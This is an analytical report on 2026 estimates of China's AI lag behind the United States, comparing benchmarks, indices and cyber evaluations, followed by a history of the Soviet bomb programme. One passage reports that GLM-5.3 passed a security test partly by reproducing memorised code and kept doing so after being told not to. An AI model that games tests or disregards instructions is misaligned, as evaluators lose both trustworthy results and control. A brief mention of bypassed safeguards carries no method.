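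Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in April and May. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 solved 42% of the tasks.

CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months to six in about two months, but part of that improvement probably comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 was not much better than V4. On seven of the eight tests given to both models, their scores were within about two points of each other, and V4 was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against 32%. The July assessment also left out abstract reasoning, which was one of V4's three weak points in May and had made up a fifth of the total weight.

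Z.ai's founder was more optimistic about the trend. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that, after GLM-5.2 came second in a global ranking, he told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model, Fable 5, before the end of 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so he was predicting that China would catch up in less than seven months.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

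Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of V4.

In early tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) by the AI evaluator Arena, K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general list of text models while costing 40% less. It added that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Fortune (2026) wrote that a Chinese developer had built a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos "months ahead of schedule".

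Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the claim most directly in his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the best Chinese models lag by six to eight months. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

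The main evidence for a gap of weeks is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of economically useful tasks. K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8. It launched 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8. scaling01 calculates that China was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind by this measure. A trend line through each country's best models gives a gap of almost three months.

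scaling01 nevertheless rejects the claim that China had caught up, and much of the argument concerns what the benchmarks cover. Moonshot published results on 35 of them. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar bias, since tasks for agents and short programming problems make up 58% of its weight. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general capability.

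Epoch AI's index is broader but had no K3 score yet, so scaling01 estimated it from early results at 155.5, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. Those results included Epoch AI's finding that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The estimate put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, and made the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. Measured by the trend lines, the lag was 6.1 months. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

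Epoch AI has since given K3 a score of 157.3, towards the upper end of scaling01's range and nearly two points above that trend. This shortens the lag, though it is hard to say by how much. On the American scores in Epoch AI's open-weight analysis, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) counts as K3's equal, and the first publicly released model clearly above K3 is GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), from 23 April. K3 would then have been 2.8 months behind at release. However, K3's score comes from a later edition than the American scores, and GPT-5.2 Pro gained almost a point between the two. If GPT-5.4 Pro gained as much, it was clearly ahead of K3 and the lag was 4.4 months.

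The lag at K3's release was therefore probably between three and four and a half months by the broadest measure. That is shorter than the estimates for the spring and close to the 3.3-month lag of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025. But it is not zero, and Fedasiuk's claim holds only for some kinds of work. scaling01 accepts that K3 was comparable to frontier American models at coding. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on GPUs. Writing kernels is useful in AI research.

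Two other considerations suggest that K3's lag understates the American lead. First, the American companies had better models than they were selling. According to Fortune, the US government had temporarily placed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and had initially told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. scaling01 suspects that the companies were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty, and that nobody would have spoken of China catching up if they had released them. If so, K3 came close to the best public models partly because American developers had stopped releasing better ones.

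Second, the catch-up time was longer than the lag. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April under Project Glasswing. The model has no official score on Epoch AI's index, but scaling01 estimates it at 161. At the trend rate, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend gives 23 December 2026, close to the Z.ai founder's forecast for Fable 5. In the longer run, the forecast depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of company. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trends, but never on the Epoch AI trends.

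### The autumn

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Samm Sacks of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies told The Korea Times the gap was "narrow and fragile".

K3's fall of six places is a poor measure of the lag in months. The leading companies were releasing models so often that K3 could lose several places in a few weeks, while the lag grew only by the two months that had passed. The lag would have reached five to six and a half months by 16 September if no other Chinese model had improved on K3.

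Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the company said the model had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark and closed the gap in coding. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in independent testing, GLM-5.3 and K3 both scored 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, a few points behind the American leaders and 7 ahead of GLM-5.2.

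A score on that index may somewhat overstate how capable Z.ai's models are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that such rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price, so the company probably cares slightly more about them than OpenAI or Anthropic do. But tuning models to public benchmarks is common across the industry, and many companies buy training data for the tests where they are behind.

In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organisation that records how long tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours by this measure. Mozilla calculated that this length was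 doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But the report's 4.4-month figure is close to Epoch AI's from May and to the longer of the two estimates for K3. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate was even more favourable to China, putting the gap at only 3% of benchmark scores in early October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

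Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of its model, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken every open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September.

A month later, China was 18 points behind on the same index. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the new ones, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up, so the 18-point gap is not comparable with the gap of a few points in August. But some of it is real, because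 the American companies had also released considerably better models.

### Nine months?

The same article warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, for two reasons drawn from other news organisations' reports that week.

Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips. They had been using Nvidia processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia to train models on hardware they could not import. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these rentals, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed planned releases because it lacked chips.

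Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute for Nvidia's, although DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do up to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and has twice the memory. China could in principle make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could manufacture enough.

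The other reason is that American companies had made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. According to Fortune, Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of doing this to its models, and on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general. Several of the leading Chinese companies deny depending on distillation. In October Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences, and American developers increasingly hide their models' chains of reasoning, which are especially useful for training. The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with these obstacles.

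How much this will slow China down depends on how much distillation was helping. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, even though American companies had more chips, data and talent. Distillation could explain that, but it's also easier to catch up when the leader has already shown which approaches work, and the tests in the index are easy to train for. scaling01 attributes at least some of the progress to distillation but doesn't claim to know how much.

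The table lists the year's main estimates. The gaps in months for GLM-5.2, and for K3 on Epoch AI's scores, come from the release-date calculations above.

| Date in 2026 | Estimator | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek | Own assessment of V4 | 3 to 6 |
| 1 May | CAISI | V4 Pro, fitted score from 16 benchmarks | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, average since January | 4 |
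| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| July | Fedasiuk | K3, overall judgement | "Caught up" |
| July | scaling01 | K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July | scaling01 | K3, estimated score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| After July | Epoch AI | K3, official score on the index | 2.8 to 4.4 |
| 15 September | Mozilla | Open against closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
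| 27 November | Tom's Hardware | Projection | Up to 9 |

The nine-month estimate is the latest and the weakest. Tom's Hardware gives no source or calculation for it. It starts from a gap of three to six months, which it attributes to Mozilla, and adds an allowance for the new restrictions. It also describes GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in intelligence. That figure seems to come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Epoch AI's Barry measured only cybersecurity.

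The number is not absurd, though. If no Chinese model had improved on K3 since July, the passage of time alone would have widened K3's lag on Epoch AI's index to between seven and nine months by 27 November. K3.1 Pro did improve on it, so the true figure was probably lower. The most recent estimate with a published method is Mozilla's, but its data end on 1 September, before the newest American models and the tighter rules on chips. CAISI's last overall assessment is older still, because its July test of K3, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cybersecurity. The evidence supports a lag of between four and nine months in late November, and narrowing that range would require a score for K3.1 Pro from Epoch AI or CAISI.

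## Why do estimates made in the same month disagree?

On 28 May 2026 Håvard Ihle, who runs a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, announced that the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of four months, dated the following day. Both estimates drew on much the same information, since Ihle took almost all his scores from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Most of the disagreement comes from choices about what to test and how to calculate the gap.

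### Public and held-out tests

Ihle's analysis, *How far behind are open models* (2026), covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. On most of them he set a threshold at every 5% of the score, then measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For several thresholds, the first closed model was OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and the first open-weight model was DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, which gives a gap of 4.3 months for each. The analysis contains about 110 gaps.

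Few benchmarks have results for every important model. Ihle left out any gap that a missing model would probably have changed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first chose which gaps to leave out, and Ihle then restored some of them but removed no others.

In May the gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. It had been growing on both since R1. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards.

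Ihle's explanation is that developers of open-weight models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to do well on popular tests, or both. Both practices help less when the questions are secret. He suspects that developers also train on the general type of task that private benchmarks contain, which would make the gap in real work even larger, but he calls this speculation.

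Part of the difference could have causes other than secrecy. The tests also differ in subject, since the private group includes abstract puzzles and research-level mathematics while the public group includes old general-knowledge exams. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have raised OpenAI's scores and made the open-weight models look further behind. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Secrecy alone therefore probably adds at most four months to the estimate.

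Ihle's method also tends to give longer gaps than Epoch AI's, even on public tests. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one threshold, Ihle replied that the model itself was not that far behind, but that it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. His average includes old gaps like this one, while Epoch AI counts only from the highest level the follower has reached.

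A fairer test of his explanation would compare a public and a private benchmark of the same skill. CAISI has roughly such a pair for software. SWE-bench Verified consists of public problems from well-known code repositories, and PortBench, which CAISI has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified (75% against 81%) and 36 points behind on PortBench (42% against 78%).

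Gaps on CAISI's scale can be roughly converted to months because, by CAISI's measurements, the American frontier has been tripling its odds of solving a task about every four months. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test, or a little over one month of progress, and five times GLM-5.2's on the private test, or between five and six months. The difference between the two results is close to the one Ihle found, although two benchmarks are a small sample.

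There is also more direct evidence that models remember public material. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. But Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it isn't clear how much more memorisation helps Chinese models.

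### A few per cent

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* traces the 2.7% to Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots the same two ratings.

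Arena users compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into ratings like chess ratings. The scale has no natural zero, so it means very little that the lead of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6%, though the votes and the 39-point lead would be the same.

On the chess scale, a 39-point lead implies that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Even a margin that small is compatible with a large difference in ability. For example, if two models answered 89 of 100 questions equally well and split those votes evenly, and the better model won every vote on the 11 hard ones, it would get 55.5% of the votes. Most people ask chatbots questions that any good model can answer, and on the hard ones they may not notice which answer is wrong. Users also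 favor answers with a pleasant style.

The gap in the Arena figures hasn't closed steadily, either. ciw.news reports that R1 came within 0.4% of the best American model in February 2025. The American lead was several times larger a year later.

Bloomberg Intelligence's October 2026 estimate of 3% comes from LiveBench, a collection of tests whose questions change regularly. A percentage of right answers at least has a true zero, but a three-point difference can represent very different amounts of progress depending on where it falls on the scale. The example below again assumes that frontier models' odds of solving a task triple every four months.

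| Follower's score | Leader's score | Ratio of the odds | Progress it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.5% | 51.5% | 1.1 | Less than two weeks |
| 90% | 93% | 1.5 | About a month and a half |
| 96% | 99% | 4.1 | About five months |

In the last row, the leader fails a quarter as often as the follower. That improvement takes months of progress but raises the score by only three points. Converting Stanford's or Bloomberg's figure into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders' scores have been rising, so neither figure contradicts an estimate of six or eight months.

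### Cybersecurity

The measured lag also depends on the subject tested, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI put the same model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got two different estimates of the gap within cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

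DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the networks it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks knowledge of cybersecurity or the ability to keep working on a long task. Both results are better for China than those from AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, which found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

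Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American assessment that followed. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On a 32-step simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. However, the most capable American models reached step 28.5. They achieved ExploitBench's most serious outcome on 20 of its 41 tasks on average, while K3 achieved it on none.

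UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Earlier in July, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57%, so K3 was still below an American model from April. That suggests a lag of at least three months on this test. The two reports' scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second.

Two estimates disagree on how far behind GLM-5.3, from August, is. NIST put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts it 6 to 7 months behind, according to a 16 October analysis by Barry and Jaeho Lee.

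Anthropic's tests support the shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's abilities with those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts in these tests, and Mythos did so in 14%.

A small difference in test scores may explain why some estimates put the lag at four months and others at six or seven. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has ever seen. A tester who finds GLM-5.3 roughly level with these models measures the lag from April, while one who finds it slightly below them measures from the models of January or February, which adds two or three months.

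In absolute terms, GLM-5.3 was well behind the newest American models. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing weeks later, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

### Mathematics

School-level mathematics tests no longer show a clear lag. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 99% on OTIS-AIME 2025 and 98% on SMT 2025, slightly above Opus 4.8 on both. Every leading model now solves nearly all the problems in these contests, so they can't show a lag even if one exists.

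FrontierMath is much harder, and its problems are private. K3 did not match GPT-5.2 Pro on it, which puts K3's lag in difficult mathematics at more than seven months, compared with about three to four and a half months on Epoch AI's whole index. Some of the extra lag may come from the test rather than the subject, since GPT-5.2 Pro is an OpenAI model and OpenAI has had privileged access to FrontierMath.

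Epoch AI found a similar lag in a very different subject, furniture assembly. Its benchmark tests whether models can interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI says open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

K3's lag varies by subject, from roughly zero in building web pages to more than seven months in research-level mathematics. Those extremes are each three or four months from its overall lag.

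### Models that outsiders cannot use

These estimates mostly date American models from their release. If a company was using a model internally before then, the United States reached that level earlier, and China's lag is longer than estimated.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had a version of it six weeks before the launch, which gave access only to selected partners. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, practically the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had this level of capability about three and a half months before the public.

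Amodei's account of DeepSeek V3 provides some older evidence. By his dates, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months before releasing it, while DeepSeek released V3 within about a month of training it.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says its figure probably understates the true gap whenever American companies have more capable models they have not released. That is certainly true of the gap in points. But a far better secret model, like a new release, doesn't affect the lag in months, which is counted from when an American model first passed the current Chinese level. The lag changes only if companies also held back the older models that did so.

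Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would cancel some or all of the correction. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai had already announced the model, so the delay doesn't show how long its staff had been using it. Outsiders don't know this for either GLM-5.3 or K3.

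Measuring the gap from when companies first use their models internally, rather than from public release, would add about 1.5 to 3.5 months if Chinese companies release immediately, judging by Mythos Preview, but nothing if they wait as long as American companies do. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about one month.

### Budgets, prompts and software

Testers have to decide how many tokens a model may use, how to word the task and which software to run it in. In its blog post *Open vs closed model gap revisited*, the company Gradient accepts only private tests that run every model in the same software, because the software increasingly determines how well a model performs.

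On the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, CAISI measured 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. A reader of Ihle's post noted that the official scores were about 69% and 85%. In that part of the scale, six points equal one to one and a half months of progress. Ihle is therefore reluctant to combine CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 with the official scores.

The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how GLM-5.2 should format its answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. A drop from 98% to 93% would look like more than four months of lost progress on the scale above, although the model's mathematical ability would be unchanged. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results, which makes the hosting faults that worry Ihle less likely.

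The token limit seems to have mattered less on AISI's short tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at a task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same American models.

Models given the same token limit can differ widely in cost. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Comparing models at equal cost might therefore favour China more than comparing them at equal token limits, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it did not try to tune its set-up for them.

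scaling01 thinks that benchmarks err in the other direction. K3 generally uses its reasoning less efficiently than the American models do, and a benchmark score ignores both this and the number of advanced chips on which each country can run its models. These things would matter a great deal in a conflict, but they are differences in how much AI a country can use rather than in how capable its best model is.

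### Who makes the estimates

Developers' own claims tend to give the shortest lags. Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding, for example, implies a lag of two months at most, while CAISI's result on PortBench implies more than four. Z.ai's investors have a large financial stake in such claims. According to CAISI, the company was worth $7 billion when it listed in January and $65 billion in July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

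The difference was even larger for V4: DeepSeek's benchmark results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight. Self-interest and the choice of tests are hard to separate here, because a developer can make its model look good by publishing the tests it does well on.

Chinese government researchers rate the United States ahead of China in AI. Liu Yin's *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (2026), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports on an index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China that gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The difference has shrunk from 22 points for 2023 to 18 for 2025, but it can't be converted into a time lag because the index covers computing infrastructure, patents and investment as well as models. The institute says the United States leads in coding, agents and mathematical reasoning,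 while China is strong in video generation.

American companies have reasons to favour both large and small estimates of the gap. A company that sells closed models would like customers to think the Chinese alternatives are much worse. But if it wants stricter rules on chip exports or open-weight models, it benefits from showing that China is close behind. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos came with a warning about the Chinese model's weak safeguards. NIST's similar estimate makes it less likely that Anthropic exaggerated, since NIST is part of a department whose secretary had called DeepSeek "far behind" a year earlier.

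The research firm SemiAnalysis sells analysis of Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances, which depend on how soon cheaper models catch up. In the firm's August study, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time they had taken in the previous era.

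By the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, American companies have usually released better ones. The time needed to match the first model can therefore keep halving while the lag behind the newest models stays about the same. Cloutier and colleagues also argue that the gap moves in cycles, growing when an American company introduces a new type of model and shrinking as others work out how to copy it. If so, estimates made at different points in a cycle would disagree even with the same method.

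### The range that remains

The percentages can't be compared with the estimates in months. The lags of one to three and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index are useful estimates for coding and agents but too short for general capability. Ihle's 8 to 10 months is probably somewhat too long, because of the problems with private tests and because his average includes old gaps. That leaves a lag of about four to eight months for publicly released models in 2026.

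By mid-autumn the upper half of that range was more likely. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, behind two American models. K3 scored 157.3, at least 8.7 points behind the leaders, or about seven months at the usual rate of progress. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro the same day, which probably narrowed the gap.

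| Main reason the figure differs | Estimate in 2026 | Gap | As a guide to the general lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Stanford HAI, March | 2.7% | Not convertible |
| Percentage of test scores | Bloomberg Intelligence, October | 3% | Not convertible |
| Coding and agent tasks | scaling01, K3, July | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Too short |
| Coding and agent tasks | yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2, June | 3.4 months | Too short |
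| Developer's own estimate | DeepSeek, V4, April | 3 to 6 months | Possibly short |
| Average on a broad index | Epoch AI, May | 4 months | Somewhat short |
| Public tests | Ihle, May | 4 to 6 months | Possibly short |
| Held-out tests | Ihle, May | 8 to 10 months | Probably long |
| Mix of public and private tests | CAISI, V4, May | 8 months | Reasonable |
| Mix without abstract reasoning | CAISI, GLM-5.2, July | 6 months | Possibly short |
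| Cybersecurity only | AISI, July | 4 to 7 months | One subject |
| Cybersecurity only | NIST, GLM-5.3, September | 4 months | One subject |
| Cybersecurity only | Barry, GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months | One subject |
| Difficult mathematics only | K3 on FrontierMath, July | More than 7 months | One subject |
| Counting from internal use | Correction based on Mythos Preview | Adds 0 to 3.5 months | Depends on Chinese delays |
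| **Range that remains** | **Publicly released models, general capability** | **4 to 8 months** | |

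## How did the Soviet Union get the bomb in four years, and who expected it?

The Soviet Union took four years to get the bomb if the count starts in August 1945, when Stalin made it a national priority, but the start date is open to argument. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a memorandum written two months after the first Soviet test, presumes that the programme began in 1943, which would mean it took over six years.

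### From a wartime laboratory to the test site

The CIA's date was about right. In early 1943, while German armies still occupied much of the country, the Soviet government set up a small laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov to find out whether a bomb was possible. Kurchatov had few people and almost no uranium. Until the end of the war his group mostly did calculations, ran small experiments and read what Soviet agents sent from Britain and the United States.

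On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee to build the bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge. The committee could take workers, materials and factories from the rest of the economy.

| Step | Date | Months after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Special Committee | 20 August 1945 | |
| First reactor (F-1, in Moscow) starts | 25 December 1946 | 16 |
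| Plutonium production reactor starts | June 1948 | About 17.5 |
| First test | 29 August 1949 | About 14.5 |

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and chemists then dissolve the uranium to extract the small amount of plutonium inside. The F-1 reactor was meant to prove that Soviet uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and to supply measurements for a much larger reactor. F-1 itself was far too weak to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The larger reactor stood near Chelyabinsk in the southern Urals, and according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, it produced the plutonium for the first test.

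Building the production reactor took longest, though not by much. The whole schedule depended on nuclear material, as it had in the United States. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the scientists at Los Alamos, who designed the bomb, were only about three days late in getting it ready once they had enough material. He said that making the material "was the hard job" and that the project had been close to failure for long periods. If another country had ordered him to repeat the work, he said, he would have worried about the production plants, not the bomb laboratory.

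The Soviet Union also had poor uranium ore. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the CIA historian Donald Steury writes that the United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. At those grades, a ton of uranium required up to two tons of the American-controlled ore but 50 to 100 tons of the Soviet ore, before processing losses. Britain and the United States were also buying up foreign supplies and restricting exports of uranium-processing equipment.

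### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team and gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information, without knowing that Fuchs was doing the same. Soviet intelligence code-named the Manhattan Project ENORMOZ. The historian Michael Gordin stresses that the Soviets knew much more about the American programme than the Americans knew about theirs.

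The bomb tested in August 1949 worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Peter Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, puts its yield at about 22 kilotons and says it may have been very similar to Fat Man, the bomb the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. Historians now generally regard the Soviet bomb as a deliberate copy. Soviet designers were working on a lighter, more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951, but copying a bomb that had already worked was safer.

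William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union "a year or two", citing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. By that estimate, the first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage, and the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

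Groves's testimony suggests why espionage did not save more time. A senator asked him how long he would need to produce a bomb if he started again with only his knowledge and experience, and no plants. Groves said about two years, compared with the almost three he had taken. So by his estimate complete knowledge saved about a year, and the spies had supplied only part of it. Espionage could still have saved the Soviet Union more than a year, because it had fewer resources to waste on methods that didn't work. But Soviet physicists had to repeat important measurements, since the stolen documents might have contained errors or deliberate falsehoods.

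Espionage is also hard to separate from the other help the Soviets had. Steury lists three other kinds: technical information that the American government published after the war, captured and recruited German scientists, and the knowledge that a bomb could work, which was public from August 1945.

The Germans helped mainly with the supply of uranium. Nikolaus Riehl, from a company that had made uranium metal under the Nazis, led a team at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow. Steury rates German expertise highly because, he writes, the physicist Werner Heisenberg had been about to build a bomb when the Americans captured him. Most historians disagree, since the German project never got a reactor working. But Riehl knew how to purify uranium in bulk, which Kurchatov needed more than theory.

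### Twenty-five days

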